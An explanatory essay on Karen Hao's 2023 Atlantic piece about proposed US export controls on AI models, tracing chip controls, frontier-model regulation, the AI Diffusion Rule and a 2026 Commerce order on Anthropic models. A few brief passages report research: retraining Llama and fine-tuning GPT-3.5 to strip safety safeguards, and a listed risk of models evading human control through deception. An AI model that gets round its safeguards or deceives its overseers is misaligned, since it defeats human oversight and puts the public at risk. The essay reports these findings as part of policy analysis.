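# Karen Hao's "The New AI Panic" and the US–China AI arms-race framing

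## Washington, China and AI before October 2023

The American journalist Karen Hao published the essay "The New AI Panic" in *The Atlantic* in October 2023. She reported that the US Commerce Department was considering export controls on advanced AI models, and argued that the idea rested on speculative threats and fear of China. Hao had been senior AI editor at *MIT Technology Review* and then covered Chinese technology from Hong Kong for *The Wall Street Journal*. She had joined *The Atlantic* that September, according to Roush (2023), in *Hao joins The Atlantic as contributing writer covering AI*, and the essay was her first byline there.

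The idea Hao reported on combined two worries that had developed largely separately. American officials had spent several years trying to slow China's progress in AI by restricting its supply of chips. In 2023 a different group, many of them at AI companies, began to argue that the next generation of models might be dangerous no matter who had them.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before a listed item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees exports of commercial products that also have military uses. It writes the rules, decides on applications and pursues violators under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

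The system is built around the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a number, a technical description and one or more reasons for control, and these reasons determine which destinations require a licence. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that restricted AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 3A090 for the chips and entry 4A090 for computers containing them, and required a licence to send either to China. It also announced that it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, described the licence requirement as a ban in practice.

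Two other tools extend the reach of the list. The Entity List names particular foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for goods that others in their country can buy without one. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or machinery. Every chip factory in the world uses at least some American equipment. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) pointed out that the United States could therefore claim jurisdiction over every chip of the restricted kind, wherever it was made.

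The list already includes software and technical know-how, so it could also include an AI model. A control would have to cover the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. This would be harder to enforce than a control on chips. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and the machines that make them need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, which gives a government repeated chances to cut off a buyer. A file of weights needs no spare parts, and a thief can copy it while the owner keeps the original. CSIS described a similar problem with chip design software. Chinese firms might keep using pirated copies, so American officials barred factories abroad from manufacturing the resulting designs. With a stolen model, the only similar step left to control is access to the computers needed to run it.

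A foreign user may not need a copy. Rasser and Wolf observed in December 2022 that neither American nor allied rules stopped anyone from providing advanced computing to Chinese customers as an online service, unless the provider knew it was for weapons of mass destruction. US export rules also generally do not cover software that its owner has made freely available, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

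### From China's 2017 plan to the American commission

The "race framing" describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. Much of the American version goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep in step with advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that the major developed countries were already trying to seize the initiative.

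The plan is good evidence of Beijing's aims but rather poor evidence of its capabilities. In it, Beijing acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top AI talent fell far short of demand. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was now "lurching into motion" behind them. Observers abroad focused on the 2030 goal, which American officials were still citing five years later.

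American policy had been fairly relaxed until then. Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, firms across the chip supply chain could sell a range of products and services in China. The first Trump administration began to tighten controls, putting the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. It found that suppliers could avoid the restriction by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 it turned to the foreign direct product rule to close that route.

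The race framing got its fullest official statement in March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress had created the commission through a 2018 defense bill, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said, "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The Washington Times (2021) quoted another line: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." The commissioners wanted large public spending on research and chip factories, as well as export "choke points" in chipmaking technology. Their aim for the export measures was limited. They advised the government to formalize its longstanding practice of keeping China's chip industry about two generations behind America's. A commission official told reporters, in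 The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, that the first protective strategy was "to run faster".

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, added a political dimension at the commission's summit that July. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), he described an "authoritarian resurgence" that Americans had failed to see coming, in which China had set out to make the internet work for autocracy. On this view, the contest was about which kind of government the technology would strengthen, as well as about market share or weapons. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after the commission closed, went further, warning that losing to China would change Americans' daily lives "in ways that will be impossible to ignore".

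The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, traced the chip policy to the commission, where Chris McGuire led research on the subject, and to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had written in favor of tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration. Work on equipment controls had begun as early as the presidential transition, and Biden had approved the broader plan by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could stock up on Nvidia's new and much more powerful chip, the H100.

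### The chip controls of October 7, 2022

The controls took effect in stages from October 7, 2022. They barred the sale to China of chips that, according to CSIS, performed at least 300 trillion operations per second and connected to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because of the second condition, the ban covered the chips that data centers link together to train large AI models but not powerful chips for game consoles. (Nvidia released modified chips for Chinese customers, which BIS banned in an update of October 17, 2023.) The controls also restricted American equipment for making advanced chips, American components for building such equipment in China, and the work of American citizens and companies in advanced Chinese chip factories.

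The government's case began with the Chinese military's use of computing. BIS stated in its rule that China was using advanced systems to make military decisions faster and more accurately, to plan and supply operations, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It said Chinese weapons designers were also using them for calculations on nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles. BIS cited a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It also said the Chinese state was using AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

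The case for barring ordinary Chinese internet companies from buying the chips also depended on "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of making commercial technology available to the armed forces. An embargo on military buyers alone achieves little if civilian buyers pass on what they buy. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, shell companies kept buying them, and the university's new supercomputers still ran on the banned chips. BIS also said that fusion makes it harder for American exporters to tell which items will end up in a weapons program. On this reasoning, the only workable way to deny the chips to the military was to deny them to everyone in China.

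Sullivan gave a broader reason three weeks before the rule appeared, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He rejected the old "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. The commission had wanted to formalize this approach eighteen months earlier. "Given the foundational nature of certain technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips," Sullivan said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." If progress in chips feeds progress in everything else, a small lead may grow or disappear. He thought that a few families of technology, with computing first on the list, would largely determine the country's success over the next decade, and that its rival was willing to spend almost without limit to overtake it.

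The two reasons support different policies. A military embargo can in principle be limited to items that matter to weapons, while a policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no obvious limit. Rasser and Wolf, who supported the controls, came close to saying this when they wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was itself a security risk, whatever the application or the user. They also acknowledged that most of the details about military use are classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the restricted chips were contributing. According to former officials who spoke to The Wire China, Biden asked for controls that were narrow and "surgical", but his instruction on technological competition with China in general was to "go for the jugular".

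Critics at the time mostly doubted that the controls would work. They argued that a ban on American chips would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had lacked. CSIS accepted that a chip ban alone would do this, but answered that the restrictions on design software and factory equipment were meant to prevent it. Other critics thought Washington was using its leverage too early. The computing power needed to train leading models was doubling about every ten months, so a later cutoff might hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast this with confidence, since researchers had a strong incentive to find methods that needed less computing power.

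The argument was about hardware. Sullivan's remark about the lead referred to chips, and BIS had restricted the means of building AI systems but not the systems themselves.

### "Frontier" models enter policy

The term "frontier model", which would bring AI models into the debate, came from AI governance research. It means a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the current limit of capability, and in 2023 it also implied possible danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) did the most to define the term for policymakers. It defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. The paper had 24 authors, including six lead authors, of whom two worked at OpenAI and one at Google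 DeepMind. The other 18 included more people from both companies, as well as people from Microsoft, universities, research institutes and a law firm. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

They gave four examples of dangerous capabilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
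- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic power
- evading human control through deception

They also explained why such models would be hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning during development, and developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is widely used. Models can also "proliferate rapidly", so safeguards on the original no longer matter.

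Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and a means of enforcement. The strongest option they discussed was requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model, and potentially to develop one. Unlike an export licence, this would apply to domestic developers whatever the nationality of their customers. It would depend on risk assessments and outside scrutiny.

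The paper acknowledged that much of this was anticipation. Existing models, it said, "do not yet appear to possess" the capabilities in question. Its definition covered models that could be dangerous as well as models known to be, because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows. It suggested the amount of computing used in training as a first way to pick out candidates, and conceded that the definition was too imprecise to write into a regulation. That seems a fair description of the state of knowledge in mid-2023, but it left regulators with a category that might not have any members yet.

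Within weeks of the paper's publication, the White House and the companies had taken up the idea. On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have new models tested internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and none had legal force. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, but this commitment covered theft and did not yet restrict sales.

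Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, common practices and contact with governments. Only companies building frontier models could join. The British government also adopted the term "frontier". *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating such models, cites the government's 2023 guidance on "frontier AI safety".

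By then, the circles working on China and on frontier models overlapped a little. Kevin Wolf, who had defended the chip controls with Rasser in December 2022, co-wrote the July paper with 23 others. The two groups' concerns also had much in common. A company in China that could not buy the chips to train a leading model might still steal, download or rent one that somebody else had trained on those chips, and Anderljung and colleagues had named the uncontrolled spread of models as one of their three central problems. An export control on the models would have addressed both concerns, at least in theory. BIS, the office with the authority to write one, was already revising its chip rules in the early autumn of 2023.

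## What the essay argued in October 2023

On October 11, 2023, Hao reported that the Commerce Department was already discussing such a rule, for frontier models in particular. Her sources were anonymous, and Commerce had published no proposal. BIS did adopt a control on model weights in January 2025, which supports her report but doesn't show how serious the discussions were in autumn 2023, when the department may only have been collecting options.

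The chip controls did not cover AI models, and they had several other gaps. Later that month, the law firm Mintz (2023) noted that Commerce was reportedly also considering limits on Chinese customers' use of cloud computing, which the chip rules had not restricted.

In the rest of the essay, Hao argued against model controls and the panic she saw behind them, in which a fear of dangerous AI had merged with a fear of China. Her position was narrow enough that a reader could believe the two countries were in an AI race, and even support the chip controls, and still agree with her about models.

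She gave five reasons:

1. The threats are hypothetical, so no one can specify which models to restrict.
2. Companies can evade technical limits, as Nvidia had done with the chips it made for China.
3. Controls would worsen relations with Beijing and cut off research exchange that helps the United States.
4. They could favor Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over firms that release their models openly.
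5. Talk of future dangers draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

The specialists in the essay included Emily Weinstein, who had studied export controls at CSET; Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which works mainly on the effects of AI already in use. Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the July paper on frontier regulation, gave the opposing view.

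### Setting a limit and getting around it

An entry on the Commerce Control List needs a technical description. Engineers can measure a chip's speed, but not the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Anderljung and his co-authors had conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

Officials could still use a proxy to specify a class of models, and the White House soon did. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This threshold measures computing rather than danger, so a wasteful developer could exceed it with a harmless model while an efficient one built a dangerous model below it. That matters little for a reporting duty, where a mistake means some extra paperwork. In an export control, a mistake either blocks a harmless sale or lets through a model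 the rule was meant to stop.

Hao's evidence that companies would get around a limit came from the chip controls. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both of its limits, one for processing speed and one for communication with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second and communicated at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. By early November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but communicated at 400 gigabytes per second, so it reached only one of the limits. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, cutting the communication speed from 900 to 400 to make the H800.

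The lower transfer speed slowed training, but not by much. If a training run on A100s spends a fifth of its time moving data between chips, the same run takes about 10 percent longer on A800s, where each transfer takes one and a half times as long (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1). Under the same assumption, a run takes 25 percent longer on H800s than on H100s. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while data is moving.

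Chinese demand was correspondingly strong. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, or roughly $10,000 each, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. (The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, described the whole amount as sold, but most of it was still on order.)

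BIS closed the gap on October 17, six days after the essay appeared. Its updated rule dropped the communication-speed test, so processing power alone could bring a chip under control. The new measure multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, with a limit of 4,800. The A800 scored 4,992 (312 × 16). BIS also set a lower limit for chips with a lot of processing power in a small area, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. According to CSET (2023), the aim was still to cut off China's access to the chips needed for high-end AI development. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its chips immediately, which put the 2024 deliveries in doubt.

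The episode supports Hao's claim that a company will design a product to fit just under a published limit. Her opponents can answer that the government noticed and changed the limit. But that took a year, and the same delay would be worse with models, because no later rule could recover weights that customers had already copied.

China could also get around a control by building its own models. Sumability's *U.S. Weighs Limiting AI Exports to China, Risking Conflict and Slowing Innovation*, an unsigned summary of the essay, says that others can "easily" recreate restricted models. That was an exaggeration in 2023. GPT-4 had been out for seven months when Baidu claimed, also on October 17, to have matched it. Still, a control works only until a rival catches up, and nobody in 2023 had a good estimate of how long that would take.

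### Relations with Beijing

Recent events supported Hao's warning about relations with China. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. In July the Commerce Ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, would need licences from August 1. On October 20, three days after the American update, Beijing announced a similar permit requirement for some kinds of graphite, a material used in batteries.

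Beijing said these measures were for security and did not call them retaliation. The timing suggests they were retaliation, though Washington may not have been the only target. The gallium and germanium measures came days after the Netherlands published its own limits on exporting chipmaking machines. The sequence shows that Beijing could withhold materials and was prepared to do so, but not how much further it would have gone over models, which China at that point mostly could not buy from American companies anyway.

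Export controls could also complicate diplomacy with China. That October the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard professor Graham Allison proposed that Biden and Xi Jinping meet privately to discuss the dangers of AI, with a joint group of scientists to continue the work. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubted that this was compatible with export controls, because Washington would be asking Beijing to help prevent the spread of dangerous models while restricting the spread of technology to China in particular.

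This objection turned out to be too pessimistic, at least about getting talks started. On November 1 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI, at a summit in Britain. Two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on the subject. Both agreements came within a month of the tighter chip rule. Agreeing to talk was easy, though, and neither government gave up anything it wanted to build.

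### What research exchange was worth

The claim that exchange with China helps the United States is easier to support. In 2015, Microsoft researchers in Beijing published ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and American laboratories have used it ever since. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and about four times as many in 2021 as in 2010. But growth had slowed to 2.1 percent between 2020 and 2021, before the chip controls existed, so a later decline alone would not prove that export rules caused it.

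The damage from model controls would depend on what they cover. American export rules generally exempt published research, so a control on weights would leave scientists free to read and write papers. The control could have a greater effect inside American companies. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If BIS treated model weights or training methods the same way, a company might need a licence before a Chinese employee could work on its best model.

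Developers in China would lose more if the controls also reached open-weight models. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 that July, and programmers anywhere could adapt them. MERICS, a German research institute on China, described Beijing as worried about losing access to foreign capital and global software communities, and thought that policies under consideration in Washington might make this worse. American developers would lose too, since they use the improvements that others make to open models, though this loss is hard to quantify.

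### Who would gain

Strict rules on frontier models would most obviously hurt Meta, because a developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw them if a regulator later objects. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had founded the Frontier Model Forum without Meta, as Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* noted. Those four companies charged for access to their best models, and a free alternative threatened that business. Regulation could plausibly reduce that threat. The Center for AI Safety, which takes the dangers of AI very seriously, expected a licensing proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to slow the open release of highly capable models.

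With export controls, though, the effect depends on how BIS treats the existing exemption for freely available software. If BIS keeps the exemption, Meta can go on publishing its weights while OpenAI needs a licence to send its own abroad. The burden then falls on the closed companies, and the controls do little to stop Chinese users who are satisfied with open models, because they can still download them. If BIS removes the exemption, putting weights on the internet amounts to exporting them everywhere, and open release of controlled models more or less ends. Only this second version would keep American open-weight models out of China, and only this version would give the four companies the commercial advantage that made Hao suspicious.

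Some evidence supported the safety case for treating open models differently. In work described by the Center for AI Safety, researchers retrained Llama to give instructions for making chemical weapons, even though Meta had worked hard to make it safe. But they also bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's closed model, GPT-3.5, through the service that lets customers adapt it. Keeping weights private does not prevent misuse, but it makes misuse easier to stop because the company can suspend a customer or withdraw the service.

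Anderljung disputed that regulation would necessarily serve the companies. The kind he had in mind could require them to wait for approval or keep a model off the market. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later study of approval rules for AI, points out that *Frontier AI Regulation* also asked the government to avoid overburdening new entrants, possibly by subsidizing smaller organizations. The study adds that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so even a modest delay may be expensive for the leading company. Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek later wrote in Lawfare that OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 had exposed the shortcomings of self-regulation.

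These points about licensing are fair, but they support the closed companies' critics in one respect. A subsidy can pay for a small firm's tests and lawyers, but it doesn't help a developer whose whole approach is to release its model weights for free. An export control would also burden the leading companies less than a domestic licence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already did not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

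Even if the four companies did stand to gain, it would not follow that frontier models were safe. If a company would warn of danger whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence either way, and someone who thought the chance of serious danger was 20 percent should still think so. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer.

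The companies' interest justifies asking for evidence from people who have nothing to sell. Little such evidence existed in 2023, as the July paper acknowledged. This lack of evidence is a better reason for doubt than the companies' motives, and Hao already relied on it in her first argument, that the threats were hypothetical.

### Present harms

Hao's last argument was that worry about frontier models draws attention away from present problems, which Sumability lists as privacy, jobs and the environment. Anderljung answered that rules for frontier models need not displace other rules. He is clearly right in principle, since a legislature can pass a privacy law and a law on dangerous models in the same year. The dispute is over whether politicians, who have limited time and tend to favor dramatic subjects, will do both.

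Shazeda Ahmed made a similar case a month after Hao in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023). She and colleagues at Princeton had been studying the field of AI safety since spring 2022, following its funding, online forums, career advice and prize competitions. She worried that its ideas might crowd out other points of view. One coalition had suggested that AI companies spend up to 30 percent of their research budgets on safety, and Ahmed thought that well-documented problems, such as discrimination by hiring software, might then seem less urgent.

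Biden's executive order had sections on workers, privacy and civil rights alongside the ones on dangerous models, so concern about future harms had not pushed present harms off the agenda. But Ahmed noted that the language on known harms was much vaguer, calling for "standards" and "guidelines" that might not be enforceable. For the largest models, the order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose requirements on private companies in the interest of national defense.

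Part of the difference is legal. Congress had given the president a strong statute for matters of defense but no equivalent for hiring software. Yet this legal difference also gives Hao's argument some support. Once officials describe a problem as one of national security, they can use powers they don't have for ordinary harms, which makes security problems easier to act on.

### Two courses of events

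Commerce had not made a public case for model controls, so the officials' side has to come from its reasons for the chip controls and from the literature on frontier models. Set beside Hao's, it looks like this:

| | What officials feared | What Hao warned of |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | An American company trains a model with dangerous abilities | Commerce restricts models because of dangers nobody has demonstrated |
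| Next | China steals, downloads or rents the model | Companies find ways around the limits, and Beijing retaliates |
| Result | China's military gains abilities that the chip controls were supposed to deny it | The United States loses research exchange, the four companies gain on their open rivals, and present harms continue |
| Main assumption | China could not soon build an equivalent model itself | The lost exchange and the conflict cost more than any delay to China is worth |

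Both could happen. Officials might be right that a model is dangerous and still write a rule that fails to contain it.

Hao's warnings were not dated predictions, but they imply five forecasts that later events can test:

1. BIS will define the controlled models by a proxy, such as the computing used in training, and will have to revise or abandon it.
2. Chinese developers will obtain models of similar ability despite the controls, by building them or by finding another route to American ones.
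3. Beijing will respond with restrictions of its own, and joint research will decline.
4. The companies that sell access to closed models will gain, and developers in the United States will release fewer of their best models openly.
5. Washington will make binding rules about frontier dangers sooner than about privacy, jobs or discrimination.

The forecasts about the proxy, retaliation and commercial advantage can be properly tested only if BIS keeps a control in force long enough to have an effect. Chinese developers might catch up without any control, which would make a control look pointless but would not show that it did harm. The forecast about binding rules depends least on BIS, because alarm over frontier models could distract Congress even if Commerce never restricted one.

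### Reception in 2023

The essay attracted little published comment in the months after it appeared. People who cared about its subject mostly argued about it without mentioning Hao, as Ahmed did in his article. Supporters of model controls published no sustained rebuttal, perhaps because the government had not yet proposed anything for them to defend.

The chip update of October 17 got far more coverage, some of it in the terms Hao objected to. Henshall (2023), in *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China*, told *TIME*'s readers that China had chosen to start "a new rivalry" and was promoting an authoritarian system built on digital technology. The article presented the controls as Washington's response. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), published by the Washington think tank CNAS four days before Hao's essay, criticized the chip controls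 on more practical grounds, calling them too blunt because they covered every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses. CNAS feared that this would eventually weaken American chip companies, and with them Washington's influence over how other countries develop AI.

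## Export controls after the essay, 2024 to 2026

The Commerce Department took fifteen months to turn the idea Hao had reported into a rule, and its plans changed along the way. In December 2023 Alan Estevez, who ran the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the bureau was looking at ways to regulate exports of open-source language models. By the following spring it was considering closed models instead. Reuters named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the likely targets. The Watch, a magazine for military and security professionals, reprinted the Reuters report in July 2024.

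Officials told Reuters that they might borrow the threshold of 10^26 training operations from Biden's executive order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, believed that no model had reached it yet, though Google's Gemini Ultra was close. The control would therefore have applied only to models that nobody had released, which was roughly Hao's complaint. Jamil Jaffer, a former White House and Justice Department official, wanted BIS to consider a model's capabilities and intended use instead. Tim Fist of CNAS defended the threshold as a temporary measure until there was a better way to measure risk.

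It was also unclear whether BIS had the authority. In May 2024 House members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the bureau explicit power to control exports of AI systems. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by a large majority that month, but it never became law. BIS went ahead under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not buy them at all. Most other countries each got a quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, though approved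 companies could obtain more.

The rule also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, as entry 4E091. The terms, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets them out, were these:

- Sending the weights of a closed model abroad required a licence for many destinations if training had taken 10^26 operations or more.
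- Companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country could skip the licence, except for arms-embargoed destinations such as China.
- Open-weight models were exempt.
- Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even above the threshold.

The control extended to weights that a foreign company had produced on American chips and to later modified versions, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). It covered only copies of the weights, so a foreign customer could still use a closed model over the internet.

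BIS exempted open models, so the controls burdened OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, the opposite of what Hao had suspected. CSIS worried that the exemption would push countries with chip quotas towards open models, many of them Chinese.

### Which models the threshold caught

A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each parameter, the computer needs about two operations per token to calculate the model's output and about four more to work out how to correct it.

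Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just enough to require a licence. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

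DeepSeek-V3 was an open model, so it was exempt anyway. But an American company could have used the same methods to train a closed model and sent it abroad without a licence. This possibility looked more serious a week after BIS announced the rule, when DeepSeek released R1 on January 20. R1 was a version of V3 with further training in working through problems step by step. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

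Hao's claim that no one could specify which models to restrict was therefore wrong as a matter of law. BIS specified them, and a developer can check its own model with a simple calculation. The harder part of her objection still holds, however. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that BIS had decided computing was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, but R1 showed how much performance could improve without more computing. As training methods improve, a growing number of capable models will fall below any fixed computing threshold, and a lower threshold would restrict many harmless models.

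### Why Washington dropped the rule

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

Those complaints were largely about chips. The countries with quotas included India, Israel and Switzerland, as well as Poland and the Baltic states, which had expected better treatment as NATO allies. American cloud companies also disliked the rule. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, but the rule's broadest authorization let an American company place no more than 7 percent of its computing in any one country outside the allied group.

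The model threshold seems to have played little part in the dispute, so the rule's failure provides little evidence about whether a model control can work. BIS formally removed the rule from the regulations only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that it had "never been enforced".

### DeepSeek and the supply of chips

R1 also started an argument about the chip controls. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost under $6 million, and on January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

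Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the reverse in an essay that week. He wrote that training costs had been falling for years and that DeepSeek was roughly on trend. Companies tend to spend such savings on better models, he argued, so the side with more chips keeps its advantage. He expected the leading models of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought the controls would determine whether China had them. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, also thought that R1 strengthened the case for chip controls.

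DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given them some support. In a 2024 interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Still, Amodei's argument shows only that controls could be useful even though DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed, so its success is better evidence of that gap than of what a tighter rule would have done.

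The evidence on Chinese chip supply is better. AI Frontiers found that the restrictions on chipmaking equipment had done the most damage. In 2019, American pressure on the Netherlands kept China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, from receiving its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is essential for making the most advanced chips in volume. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chinese companies had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. Lutnick had an interest in making the controls look effective, but even twice his figure would have been well short of Chinese demand.

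The ban on the chips themselves was evaded on a large scale. Until 2024 a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, ten times Lutnick's figure for Huawei's annual production. Others smuggled Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to serve large numbers of users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service after R1 came out. But according to press reports, as many as 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been unused, so poor management accounts for some of the difficulty.

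The US government then reversed its policy on which chips China could buy. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the October 2023 performance limit of 4,800, and it scores 2,368, about half the limit. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent. The H200 scores 15,832, more than three times the 2023 limit.

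Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying H200s because it wanted them to buy Chinese chips. They take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the best models regardless of its other goals. Beijing's policy also makes the effect of the American controls harder to measure from then on, since some of the shortage was China's own choice.

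### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first export control on an AI model that a company had to obey was a letter in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organizations for cyberdefence.

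At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce, signed by Lutnick. BIS can use such letters to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the usual public process. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This applied equally to a bank in Toronto, a bank in Beijing and an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, so the order did not single out China.

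Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

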